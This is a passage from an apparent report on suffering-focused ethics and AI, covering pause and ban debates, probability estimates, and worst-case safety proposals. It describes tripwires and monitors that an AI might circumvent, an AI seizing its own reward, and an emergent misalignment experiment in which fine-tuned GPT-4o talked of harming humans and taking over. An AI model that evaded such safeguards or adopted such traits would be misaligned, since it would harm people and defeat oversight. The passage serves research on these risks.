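Suffering-focused organisations acted on these ideas. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which ran the Foundational Research Institute, circulated advice to people who write about suffering in the long-term future. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worry that readers might try to cause human extinction if they believe that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should maximise expected value even against the wishes of nearly everyone else, and that one should act on unusual ideas.

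The guidelines therefore recommend writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". Writers who do discuss whether it could be should include some of the best arguments against their own position, and should put honesty before cooperation if the two conflict. The guidelines don't discuss a ban on AI, but they say that attempts to cause extinction or otherwise curtail civilisation's "upside potential" would very likely fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering. They also predict that mistrust would shut suffering reducers out of valuable networks and AI alignment work.

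The other side made commitments too. Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*. In it, he asks people who work to prevent extinction to acknowledge that a surviving civilisation might still contain great suffering, and to mention ways of reducing it where appropriate. Shulman, Bostrom and MIRI endorsed the document.

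In the same year, Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year, $1 million grant to EAF, with Beckstead as one of the grant's two investigators. Open Philanthropy said it had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work because speculative writing about suffering could be counterproductive if communicated carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage more emphasis on "shared objectives between different value systems".

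The grant averaged $500,000 a year, equal to about half of the Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF's) 2020 budget of $994,000. In its plans for that year, EAF said it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the grant as an example. It had also decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research, partly because of feedback from others in effective altruism, though it considered the research more pressing anyway. In May 2019 it held a workshop for 21 researchers from leading institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind.

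The clearest benefits that suffering reducers have received for cooperating are money, attention from researchers and a promise that others would mention their concerns. They obtained no commitment about how to build advanced AI. The fairness of the exchange is also disputable. One commenter on EAF's plans pointed out that people who value happiness and suffering equally should already worry about futures full of suffering, so they give up little by mentioning them. Suffering-focused writers, by contrast, had to present arguments against their own values. Jonas Vollmer of EAF replied that the two sets of guidelines made fairly similar demands, and that nuanced arguments would persuade more people.

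Knutsson (2019), a doctoral student in philosophy who had worked at the Foundational Research Institute, was harsher, arguing that the guidelines suppressed pessimistic views about ethics and the future. He wrote that EAF had told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed them, and he gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without them. He did not accuse anyone at EAF of bad intentions, but he ended his affiliation with it. When he asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, it replied that it had nothing to add to its public grant page, according to the correspondence he published.

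His evidence doesn't establish that the funder bought silence. EAF's managers had their own reasons for caution, and Tomasik had warned about a "despised group" years before the grant. EAF did admit that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner.

Suffering-focused writers have published few arguments for a permanent ban, but anyone who followed the guidelines had a reason not to publish one, even if they believed it. The public writing of this small circle may therefore understate how many of its members would prefer a world without superintelligence.

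### Different allies

Between 2011 and 2013, when Tomasik wrote about cooperation, the people he hoped to win over wanted humanity to survive, develop advanced AI and spread into space. Many people who fear extinction now want to halt AI, at least for a time. MIRI, the clearest example, endorsed Beckstead's guidelines in 2019, but by 2025 its researchers had drafted their treaty. A suffering reducer who supports a moratorium today would be joining some of the people Tomasik feared antagonising.

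Campaigning for a permanent ban would antagonise people such as Yudkowsky and Soares, who hope that humanity will eventually reach the stars. It would put campaigners at odds with both the AI companies and most of the people who want to restrain them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk was drafting policies to propose to AI companies, and it needs people at those companies to listen. Campaigning for a moratorium might make those conversations harder, since Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejects a pause. This risk is probably smaller than it was, because many employees of AI companies now want tools to slow AI down. One organisation could also advise companies while another campaigns, but the field is so small that outsiders may not distinguish between them.

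Suffering reducers who back a moratorium still have to decide how to argue for it. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* recommends talking about suffering. It argues that leaders have grown used to warnings of extinction but might slow down if they imagined their children living in constant pain under an AI. Its precedent is the fear of hell that led medieval nobles to pay for cathedrals. A commenter objected that s-risks are even more speculative than extinction, and that comparisons with hell would sound like religious prophecy in scientific language. Neither the essay nor the commenter offered data on how leaders respond to such warnings.

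In 2025 one of PauseAI's suffering-focused supporters proposed on an effective altruism forum arguing for a moratorium on the basis of extinction risk instead. The supporter thought this would communicate the danger to the public more effectively and would be less likely to backfire in the ways that worry suffering-focused people at organisations such as the Center on Long-Term Risk. It would presumably also avoid associating concern for suffering with hostility to humanity's future.

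This approach is honest if the campaigner believes the extinction argument and would accept ending the moratorium once its conditions were met. It becomes deceptive if they secretly want a permanent halt and plan to obstruct its end. Allies who found out would have good reason to feel betrayed, and suffering reducers would risk the reputation Tomasik feared.

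## Whether stopping AI would reduce suffering

The fifth premise is that even a successful halt might not reduce suffering and could increase it. This uncertainty makes the loss of allies harder to accept.

How serious this doubt is depends on what the halt leads to. The value of a permanent ban depends on how much suffering superintelligence would add or prevent overall. A pause is usually meant to end in superintelligence under human control, so its value depends largely on whether such an AI would cause less suffering than an uncontrolled one. Someone could be confident that superintelligence would cause terrible suffering but have no idea whether human control would reduce it.

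In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for a grim forecast of AI development, proposed a halt of this second kind, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough for the world to be ready.

### A future with superintelligence or without it

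Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. He found that most ways colonisation could reduce suffering had a counterpart that would increase it at least as much. For example, colonists might rescue suffering animals on other planets. But nobody has found any such animals, environmentalists might want to leave them alone, and colonists might instead spread Earth's own wildlife, which we know can suffer. Colonists might also persuade aliens to stop running painful simulations, but they might run simulations themselves, and these would probably contain minds more like ours than the aliens' simulations would.

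Tomasik's most general argument is about energy. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured more could run far more minds. He expects space colonisation to increase total suffering even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals and humanity were committed to helping them. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Suppose a civilisation used all of the Sun's light for computation, and a millionth of that computation involved as much suffering per unit of energy as life on Earth does. The result would be about 2,000 times Earth's suffering.

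The weak point is the assumption that a fixed share of computation will involve suffering. Engineers might find that suffering serves no purpose and leave it out. Jacy Reese Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, lists this as an argument for optimism, along with the possibility that minds able to suffer will also have the power to protect themselves. He also raises the opposing possibility that the future will contain huge numbers of small, strange minds with no political power and nothing to offer in a bargain.

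Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, scored about twenty such arguments and combined his scores in several ways. The value of human expansion came out highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent and weakly positive 30 per cent. He counts a unit of happiness as equal to a unit of suffering, so his pessimism doesn't depend on a suffering-focused view. His combined 70 per cent for negative outcomes doesn't confirm Tomasik's figure, because Tomasik's ignores happiness altogether and Anthis adjusted his own towards the views of people he had talked to. He recommends treating all such estimates with great caution.

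A common reply to pessimism is that humanity should keep its options open. If people later realise that expansion would be bad, they can stop, but extinction is permanent. Tomasik answers that this assumes future people will do the right thing. He thinks that if they discovered an immense new source of computing power, most would use it to create more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. The reply is also weaker against a ban on AI than against extinction, because people could later lift a ban but might be unable to switch off a superintelligence once somebody had built one.

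The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* notes that technology has enabled massive increases in suffering on Earth, even though it has plausibly raised the average quality of human life. Factory farming is the obvious example. But a ban would give up whatever good superintelligence might do. Sotala and Gloor argue that superintelligence could prevent s-risks as well as cause them, and disease, cruelty and the suffering of wild animals would continue without it. If Tomasik is right about energy, however, the suffering that superintelligence could relieve on Earth is very small compared with what it could create elsewhere.

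### If aliens would come instead

The case for expanding into space looks stronger if another civilisation would otherwise colonise the same region. Tomasik thinks humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilisation, so if they stayed on Earth, they might leave the galaxy to a crueller civilisation.

In Tomasik's calculation about pre-empting aliens, the aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering and colonists guided by human values would cause 0.5. He assumes an even chance that human values lose control, in which case Earth's expansion would also cause 1 unit. The expected harm of Earth's expansion is therefore 0.75 units, so it is the lesser evil only if the probability that aliens would otherwise come is above 0.75. Tomasik suspects that even odds of losing control are too optimistic. If the chance of losing control is 80 per cent, the probability that aliens would otherwise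 come has to be above 0.9.

These figures treat a rogue AI as exactly as harmful as aliens. Tomasik therefore worked out a second version, in which a rogue AI causes h units of suffering and aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. With even odds of losing control, expansion from Earth is now the lesser evil only if

P > (h + 0.5) / (h + 1).

| Suffering caused by a rogue AI (h) | Expansion is the lesser evil if P is above |
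|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.95 |

The threshold approaches 1 as h grows, because the risk of a rogue AI then outweighs any difference between human and alien values. Humans who expanded to keep aliens out would certainly create that risk, so expanding for this reason would be justified only if aliens were almost certain to create it otherwise.

Tomasik doubts that P is above 0.75 because so little is known about why we see no aliens. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he gives a 67 per cent probability to the "Rare Earth" explanation, that planets with complex life are extremely uncommon. If aliens would come under every explanation except this one, P would be 0.33. In the first version of the calculation, staying at home would then cut expected suffering from 0.75 to 0.33, a little over half.

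He also questions whether human colonists would cause less suffering than alien ones. The minds they created would be more like ours, so more of them might suffer in ways we would recognise as suffering. If human expansion were as bad as alien expansion, even the certainty of aliens would not justify it on these grounds. The calculation therefore gives little reason to oppose a permanent ban, provided the ban kept humans from colonising space, which Vinding thinks they might do even without superintelligence.

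### Human control and uncontrolled AI

Tomasik is much less sure about control. In a table of his beliefs on the same website, he gives 52 per cent to the claim that human-controlled AGI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI. He warns that most of the numbers are "quick intuitive guesses". One entry uses 2015 as its point of comparison, so the table probably predates today's language models.

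Tomasik's essay on astronomical suffering explains why he is almost evenly split on whether an uncontrolled AI or humans would cause more suffering. A standard example of an uncontrolled AI is the paperclip maximiser, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Tomasik thinks such an AI could cause considerable suffering even after humans were gone, because a generally intelligent system would also do science, perhaps with experiments on sentient creatures, and would need great numbers of intelligent robots to run its mines and factories. It would have no sympathy to restrain it. Humans would have some sympathy, but they would also be more interested in creating minds like their own, and might simulate nature for its beauty or make digital pets.

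In the same table, Tomasik gives a 53 per cent probability that MIRI, which then worked mainly on alignment, reduces suffering in the far future. He gives exactly 50 per cent to the claim that faster technological innovation increases it. By these estimates, neither more alignment research nor slower technological progress would clearly reduce suffering, although a pause on AI alone could have a different effect from a general slowdown.

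Pablo Stafforini answered the same questions in *My beliefs, updated*. He put the probability that human control would mean less suffering at only 5 per cent, and the probability that human colonisation would cause net suffering at 10 per cent, compared with 72 per cent in Tomasik's table. Stafforini's two answers are hard to reconcile if he used "net suffering" as Tomasik does, to mean suffering caused minus suffering prevented. He may have meant suffering minus happiness, in which case he could think that humans would create a great deal of both, and uncontrolled AI little of either. Someone who accepted his 5 per cent estimate and cared only about suffering would have a reason to oppose a pause that made human control more likely.

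Control can matter even if the probability that it reduces suffering is near one half, because that probability doesn't measure how much suffering control would prevent or add. Suppose control prevents 10 units of suffering if it helps and adds 2 if it hurts. With a 52 per cent chance of helping, its expected benefit is 5.2 - 0.96, or about 4.2 units. If it instead prevents 2 units or adds 10, with the same odds, it does about 3.8 units of expected harm. To decide whether to support a pause, a suffering reducer needs to estimate these amounts as well as the odds.

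If the sizes are equal, the main benefit of a pause may come from the chance that it never ends. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that human control reduces expected suffering by only 2 per cent, and that a pause raises the probability of control from 50 to 80 per cent. The extra control prevents 0.3 × 2 per cent, or 0.6 per cent, of the expected suffering from AI. A 1 per cent chance that the pause becomes permanent would prevent about 1 per cent. Barnett fears that a short pause might turn into a very long one, but for people with Tomasik's values that possibility would then be the best argument for a pause.

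### Near misses

One reason to doubt the value of better control is that trying to achieve it can produce an AI whose goals are almost the intended ones. Such an AI would probably create many creatures much like us, which could suffer, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no interest in creating minds.

Tomasik's essay on the subject, also on Reducing Suffering, opens with an extreme case. Engineers give an AI a perfect description of what humanity values and tell it to maximise it, but an error reverses the sign, so the AI minimises what humanity values and fills the galaxies with torment. Tomasik calls this a toy example, since engineers could guard against it with checks and independent copies of the goal. But small errors do sometimes reverse a message. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked the campaign's computer staff about a suspicious email. The staff member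 who replied meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which helped hackers get into the chairman's account, whereas a garbled answer would have done no harm.

In a more realistic case, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, and it gets happiness slightly wrong. The minds it creates suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Suffering would be much less dense than in the sign-error case, because the AI would cause it by accident, but the total could still be astronomical.

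There would be almost no near misses without alignment research, since nobody would be steering AI towards human values, and none if the research were perfect. The risk must therefore peak somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak we are on. This matters because a pause is usually meant to give alignment researchers more time. The invented figures below illustrate how whether a pause helps could depend on its length. In this example, an AI with unrelated goals and a fully aligned one each cause 1 unit of suffering, in keeping with Tomasik's near-even odds, and a near miss causes 10.

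| | Unrelated goals | Near miss | Fully aligned | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80% | 2% | 18% | 1.18 |
| Short pause | 55% | 6% | 39% | 1.54 |
| Long pause | 10% | 1% | 89% | 1.09 |

On these figures, a short pause increases suffering because researchers learn to aim AI at human values before they learn to hit them reliably, while a long pause reduces suffering slightly.

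Tomasik doesn't conclude that near misses are worse overall than other outcomes. An AI that got happiness slightly wrong might still understand enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate them if that were useful. Another near-miss AI might misunderstand what a mind is and create hardly any minds. If near misses caused 1 unit, like everything else, all three rows of the table would come to 1. He thinks the sign error and similar but more plausible errors could be bad enough to outweigh these considerations even if they are very unlikely, but he has no firm opinion. He does think there are better ways to deal with near misses than increasing or reducing ordinary alignment research, above all studying how to avoid them.

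### Vinding's doubts about a pause

In "Thoughts on AI pause", Vinding objects to how people talk about "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. Such talk implies that futures are bad if humanity loses control of AI and dies out, and good if it keeps control. He says this isn't accurate "even to a first approximation". Humans have often been cruel or indifferent, and they would go on competing with one another for power. He considers preventing horrific outcomes roughly as urgent under human control as under AI control.

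His doubt that realistic pauses would be beneficial extends to almost every impartial set of values, and he thinks most advocates of a pause are overconfident. His post does little to establish this, because he mainly refers readers to another writer's critique. He also argues that effort would be better spent on worst-case AI safety or on persuading more people to work on s-risks. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a pause being bad.

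The suffering-focused writers Jon Leighton and David Veldran share his worry about human values. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), they describe an uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values, which would pursue what present-day societies want without anyone being able to correct it. It might expand factory farming, spread wild animals to new places or copy human lives that contain severe chronic pain. They recommend keeping AI under responsible human control and cooperating internationally around compassionate values, but they do not recommend a ban.

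The suffering-focused organisations have said little in public about a pause. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* says only that slowing or pausing development "raises difficult questions". It expresses almost as much caution about alignment research, which might make AI easier to misuse. It suggests a middle course of building a field of suffering-focused AI governance and studying neglected subjects such as artificial suffering, while staying "ready to act more directly if necessary".

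### The suffering-focused case for a moratorium

Colbourn, the PauseAI donor who defended a moratorium in the 2025 online exchange, objected that Vinding never justifies treating the two kinds of outcome as equally urgent. He argued that superintelligence would be far more powerful than humanity, so the suffering it could cause would very probably far exceed any that humans could cause. He called this a massive asymmetry in favour of preventing superintelligence.

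This is a good argument if the alternative is humans without superintelligence. But Vinding was writing about who controls advanced AI, and humans who controlled a superintelligence could use its power. A cruel dictator with an obedient superintelligence might cause as much suffering as an AI that nobody controls. So Colbourn's argument supports a permanent ban, or a moratorium for as long as it lasts, but doesn't show that eventual human control would make a pause worthwhile. A superintelligence would also have more power to prevent suffering, so its power is a reason not to build it only if the harm is likely to exceed the good, which Tomasik estimates at 70 per cent.

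The PauseAI supporter who preferred to campaign on extinction risk was worried about more than s-risks. Powerful AI might cause some intense suffering long before anyone colonises space, for instance through war or repression. A delay would postpone that suffering and perhaps prevent some of it, whatever one thinks of the 52 per cent. But it would also postpone any cures AI might have found for painful diseases, so the near-term effects of a pause are uncertain too.

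The more general argument for a delay is that it would give s-risk researchers more time. There are few of them, and the technical problems they study are new. If somebody would otherwise build superintelligence in 2031, a delay until 2040 would give them roughly fourteen years instead of five. They could use the extra time to develop protection against near misses, which ordinary alignment research might not provide. A supporter of worst-case safety work could therefore want a moratorium so that the work is more likely to be ready in time. Vinding is right to treat the two as competitors for the same money and effort, but each would also make the other more valuable.

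Michael Dickens, who writes about priorities in effective altruism, makes a broader version of this case in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*. His subject is the problems that would remain if researchers solved alignment. He lists eight:

- misuse
- AI that disregards animals
- the welfare of AI systems
- s-risks from conflict
- the gradual disempowerment of humanity
- permanent mass unemployment
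- coups and the concentration of power
- moral error

He says the future could be catastrophically bad if even one of these problems remains unsolved, so working on them one by one is less promising than a moratorium, which would provide more time for all of them.

If each of the eight problems has an independent 80 per cent chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving them all is 0.8^8, or about 17 per cent. An organisation that guaranteed a solution to one would raise this to only 21 per cent, but a pause that increased each problem's chance to 90 per cent would raise it to 43 per cent.

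This reasoning suits someone who wants a flourishing future, which any of the eight failures might spoil. It suits a suffering reducer less well, because total suffering is mostly the sum of the separate harms. Preventing a war between AIs that would torture simulated people is worth nearly as much even if there is also mass unemployment. This objection largely undermines Dickens's reason for thinking less of targeted work, but not his point that a pause helps with several problems at once.

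Dickens also answered people who would leave these problems to an aligned superintelligence. If developers fix its values in advance, they have to get the moral questions right before they build it. If they make it corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and does what its operators want, whoever gets hold of it first could use it to take over the world. One commenter replied that a superintelligence which really shared someone's values would solve every problem on the list from that person's point of view, leaving only a political struggle over whose values it had. Dickens thought this struggle was the problem, because the power-hungry would almost certainly win it. He added that the result might even be worse than extinction if the winners were vindictive enough to torture their enemies forever. Another commenter proposed an AI whose values could change only through a legitimate process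 with many parties. Dickens doubted that anyone knew how to build one. The commenter favoured pausing or at least slowing down anyway.

He also "can't confidently say" that campaigning is the best use of effort, only that nothing else looks clearly better. He accepts that a global pause would be hard to achieve, but complains that research agendas on these problems usually don't consider one, even to reject it.

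The companion essay *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* gives another reason to pause. AI companies have some interest in solving alignment but mostly don't care about the other problems, so they are unlikely to solve them unless they are made to wait. The essay also gives a reason to hesitate, which is that most other people don't care about AI welfare or wild animals either, and an aligned superintelligence might handle these problems better than humans would, even if nobody had asked it to. It also considers developing human-level AI first, using it to work on the hard questions, and pausing only before superintelligence. That plan would require AI that was already fairly safe, and somebody would still have to stop development at the right moment.

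### What people would do with more time

Vinding and PauseAI's suffering-focused supporters largely agree on how much suffering matters and disagree mainly about facts. Colbourn's argument for a ban depends on how far humanity could spread without superintelligence and how much suffering that spread would cause. The value of a pause depends on how much suffering a near miss would add, whether extra research would make one less likely, and what people would come to value during the pause.

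Tomasik thinks it plausible that human values will improve for at least the next few decades, which would be a reason to delay AI. In his table of estimates, he gives a 60 per cent chance that by 2100 most people will regard factory farming as a great evil of the past, but only a 15 per cent chance that wild-animal suffering will be a mainstream moral issue by then. A delay until 2040 would leave time for only a small part of this change. A moratorium might leave time for much more of it if it lasted until the end of the century.

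Anthis counts humanity's moral progress since the Enlightenment as a reason for optimism, but cautions that this progress has mostly benefited a narrow range of beings and may not extend to digital minds. The spread of factory farming over the same period is strong evidence for his caution. A pause would give people time to become more compassionate but little reason to, so its value for reducing suffering depends partly on whether moral advocates can use the time well.

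### A moratorium on artificial consciousness

A much narrower ban would target machine suffering directly. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He gives priority to reducing suffering and cites Vinding's book in support. He fears an "explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning a vast increase in conscious experiences that those having them would avoid if they could. He thinks evolution has already caused one such explosion in animals, and he wants to prevent a second in machines.

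He argues that nobody should risk a dramatic and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Artificial consciousness carries such a risk, and nobody can calculate its size because there is no good theory of consciousness or suffering that applies to machines. Until there is, he thinks people should not take the risk. He also warns that if a form of suffering made AI systems learn faster, companies would have a motive to build it in.

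Metzinger combines the moratorium with a research programme. He proposes four conditions that he thinks any being must meet to suffer. Two of them are that it is conscious and that it has a conscious model of itself to which the pain can belong. If he is right, engineers could prevent a system from suffering by making sure it fails any one of the four. The moratorium is what this report calls a conditional prohibition, because governments could lift it before 2050, refine it or extend it, depending on what researchers learn.

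The research could itself cause harm. Vinding pointed out to Metzinger that a better understanding of suffering would help malevolent people create it more efficiently. Metzinger agrees and wants the programme to make preventing misuse a priority. He also concedes that the work needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to produce it.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's proposed moratorium is unsound as he formulated it and rests on a category error. If machines can't be conscious, the moratorium would protect nobody. But Metzinger claims only that we don't know whether they can be, so a critic would have to resolve that uncertainty to defeat his argument.

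The word "knowingly" creates a more practical difficulty. The ban would not cover developers who sincerely believed that their systems could never be conscious, but it would stop those who took the possibility seriously, so it would restrict the most conscientious developers first. Regulators could avoid this by deciding for everyone which systems carried a risk. But if they judged that large language models did, the narrow ban would become a ban on much of frontier AI.

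Gloor advises choosing targeted remedies, and Metzinger's proposal fits that advice better than a ban on superintelligence does, since it would allow any superintelligence that carried no known risk of consciousness. People who want advanced AI for medicine or wealth would also have to give up much less. But an unconscious superintelligence could still help people run larger factory farms or oppress one another, and could still fight other AIs. A moratorium that ended in 2050 would also not protect digital minds created afterwards, unless governments had by then learned enough to extend or replace it.

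## Safety work aimed at the worst outcomes

The sixth premise is that researchers can develop safeguards that make the worst outcomes less likely or less severe if somebody builds advanced AI. Gloor (2016) made the original argument for this premise in *Suffering-focused AI safety* and credits Tomasik with the central idea.

Gloor writes that people have to succeed at four things to bring about a utopia. First, the right group has to build the first superintelligence. Second, its members have to know how to give an AI good values. Third, they need a satisfactory account of what those values are. Fourth, they might have to work out how an AI should make decisions and protect it against failures that are hard to foresee. If each of these had an independent 70 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed only 24 per cent of the time. But some failures are much worse than others, and Gloor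 thinks it is easier to avoid some of the possible outcomes than to achieve one very specific outcome.

This is plausible for outcomes that need special conditions, such as an AI that wants to torture people. It is less plausible for suffering that would happen by default, which Gloor himself expects if an AI is indifferent to suffering. Preventing that would require giving the AI a lasting aversion to suffering, which may be nearly as hard as giving it good values in general.

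### Three ways to fail

Gloor divides the bad outcomes into three types. The first is *controlled AI gone bad*, in which the AI has exactly the goals its builders intended, but those goals are bad. Religious fundamentalists might build an AI to punish sinners. Libertarians might build one that gives every living person a galaxy to rule, with no limits on what the owners do to the inhabitants. An AI built to maximise happiness might accept vast suffering along the way because preventing it would use up resources. Safeguards against losing control of the AI would not prevent these outcomes, so Gloor proposes spreading better values, promoting cooperation between value systems and supporting the AI project with the best values.

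The second type is the near miss. Gloor recommends solving the most dangerous problems first, so that further progress in alignment is unlikely to end in a near miss. Researchers could compare ways of specifying an AI's values by how bad the result would be if each one failed, then work on the one least likely to fail terribly.

The third is uncontrolled AI. In Gloor's examples, as in Tomasik's, the suffering is a by-product of the AI's work and research, or of wars with other AIs. Gloor concludes that an AI with a modest goal might therefore cause more suffering than one with an ambitious goal. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to limit its simulations, because each one uses matter that could become paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip needs very little to achieve it, which leaves a galaxy of resources for research and defence. Gloor notes, however, that the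 AI with the modest goal might also be easier to bargain with.

He suggests finding out which approach to building AI would fail worst, and developing ways to control or shut down AIs built that way. His candidate was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. A system that seized control of its own reward would have little else to use resources for, much like the paperclip protector. The suggestion is still relevant because companies now use reinforcement learning to train their leading models, though nobody knows whether such a model would end up caring only about its reward.

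### Backup goals

Gloor also wanted researchers to prepare for the case where control fails anyway. His main proposal is a backup goal, which would work like this:

1. Designers give an AI a main goal, such as promoting human values as they understand them.
2. They set safety criteria that the AI's version of this goal has to meet.
3. They add a simpler, less ambitious goal that is unlikely to lead to much suffering.
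4. If the main goal fails the criteria, the AI drops it and pursues the simpler one.

In the earlier example of a short pause, which used invented figures, the risk of a near miss raised expected suffering from 1 unit to 1.54. A backup that caught half the near misses and reduced the harm from each one it caught to 1 unit would lower expected suffering to 1.27.

Gloor says it is difficult to choose criteria that people with different values can accept and to make sure the backup starts only when it should. If the backup also replaced a tenth of the fully aligned AIs by mistake, expected suffering would still be 1.27, but the chance of a fully aligned AI would fall from 39 to about 35 per cent. Suffering reducers might not mind, but nearly everyone else would, including the people building the AI. Gloor's claim that his safeguards are at worst "unobjectionable" to almost all other value systems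 is therefore true only if such mistakes are rare.

Teams uninterested in safety would have little reason to install a backup, so Gloor proposes that they use *dummy goals* in early research. A dummy goal should be easy to program and interesting enough for researchers to measure their progress with, and should lead to a tolerable outcome if the AI unexpectedly becomes very powerful.

Both proposals assume that designers write down an AI's goal and can replace it. A language model learns its dispositions from enormous amounts of text and then from further training, so it has no line of code stating a goal that designers could replace. Nobody has shown how to install a second goal that takes over when the first turns out to be flawed. The aim of making failures less harmful still applies to language models, but the proposed mechanism is hard to apply to them.

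Gloor proposed targeted safety work on the condition that it not speed up AI development, either in general or in the approaches that are hardest to control. This condition is hard to meet because research that makes an AI more reliable often makes it more useful too.

### Many safeguards or a safe distance

Tobias Baumann tried to make the idea more concrete in a list of research topics, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*. He warned that many, if not all, of these topics might be infeasible.

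Baumann first discusses redundancy. Engineers might combine a rule against causing suffering, a separate neural network that watches for dangerous plans, and a requirement that the AI ask permission before it creates new sentient beings. If five safeguards each had an independent 30 per cent chance of stopping a disaster, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one worked. But an AI clever enough to get round one might get round them all, so their failures would probably not be independent. Baumann recognises this and thinks the first line of defence should be to give the AI no incentive to remove its safeguards. He says nobody has a rigorous way to do that.

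He also suggests tripwires, which are traps that shut down an AI if it takes a tempting but forbidden opportunity. One trap might appear to offer a large gain in exchange for creating vast suffering, and another, power through extortion. A superintelligence might recognise both as traps. In another proposal, one team of AIs presents a plan to a human judge, a second team looks for flaws, and a third argues that the plan could lead to an s-risk. Baumann would also make test environments safer by keeping an untested AI from modelling other minds, since it might simulate minds that suffer or learn to threaten real ones.

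Many of these safeguards require a system that can recognise suffering, so Baumann wants researchers to define suffering technically and train networks to detect it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) proposes nearly the opposite in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, arguing that the design of an AI should be far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death. Telling an AI exactly what to avoid can make that outcome more likely, because an AI that contains a complete description of what humans value is vulnerable to the sign error that Tomasik imagined, and a blackmailer could use the description to find the most effective threat.

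Yudkowsky considers making the AI hate something harmless above all else, such as a piece of paper with a particular meaningless number on it, so that if the sign of its values flipped, it would fill the universe with those pieces of paper. He thinks this would fail, because the AI would notice that the number is a threat only because the AI was told to hate it, and would leave that instruction out of its successors. He prefers to build an early AI for limited tasks and never give it a full account of human values. If people had to label outcomes for it, they could use a single label for "dead or worse", so that it would never learn which outcomes are worse than death.

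Like Gloor, he relies on the worst outcomes being a small share of the possible ones. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, but most simple goals would lead an AI to kill everyone, and it would have to bring about very particular outcomes to do worse. It is therefore reasonable to try to stay far away from those outcomes.

Yudkowsky's advice is hard to follow with a language model, which learns from many descriptions of torture and cruelty before developers start training it as an assistant. Developers can still influence whether the model treats this material as information about the world or as a guide to how it should behave. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now studies a version of this question.

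### Malice and personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses mainly on AI that deliberately creates suffering. It covers spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, and how training can produce them. CLR's earlier empirical work mostly measured traits that might lead to suffering through conflict. The newer agenda also includes motives for cruelty unrelated to conflict, and aims more to understand and steer such traits than to measure them.

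For someone who mainly fears extinction, it may hardly matter whether an AI kills everyone out of malice or indifference, but the difference is enormous for someone trying to reduce suffering. An indifferent AI would cause suffering only where it was useful. Gloor observed in 2016 that none of his scenarios for uncontrolled AI involved much suffering in the things the AI was trying to build. A malicious AI, by contrast, would have suffering as a goal and would spend resources on causing more of it.

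Even a small chance of malice could matter. Suppose one powerful AI in a thousand is malicious and causes 1,000 times as much suffering as an indifferent one. Malice would then account for about half of the expected suffering, and halving its probability would prevent about a quarter of the total. If a malicious AI were only ten times as bad, halving its probability would prevent about 0.5 per cent.

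CLR approaches the problem through *personas*, which it loosely defines as collections of tendencies that go together. For example, a model learns from its training text that people who sneer at others also tend to lie to them, so training it to show one trait may bring out the other. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a similar idea, in which a language model first learns to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to.

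### Emergent misalignment

The main evidence that narrow training can change a model's whole character comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. Niels Warncke of CLR was a lead author, according to Taylor (2025) in *Summer Update 2025*.

The experimenters fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They used 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When they then asked the model about other things, its answers included praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and talk of harming humans and taking over the world. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave maliciously much more broadly.

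The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that the experimenters had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The fairer estimate is 6 per cent, from 48 questions chosen in advance.

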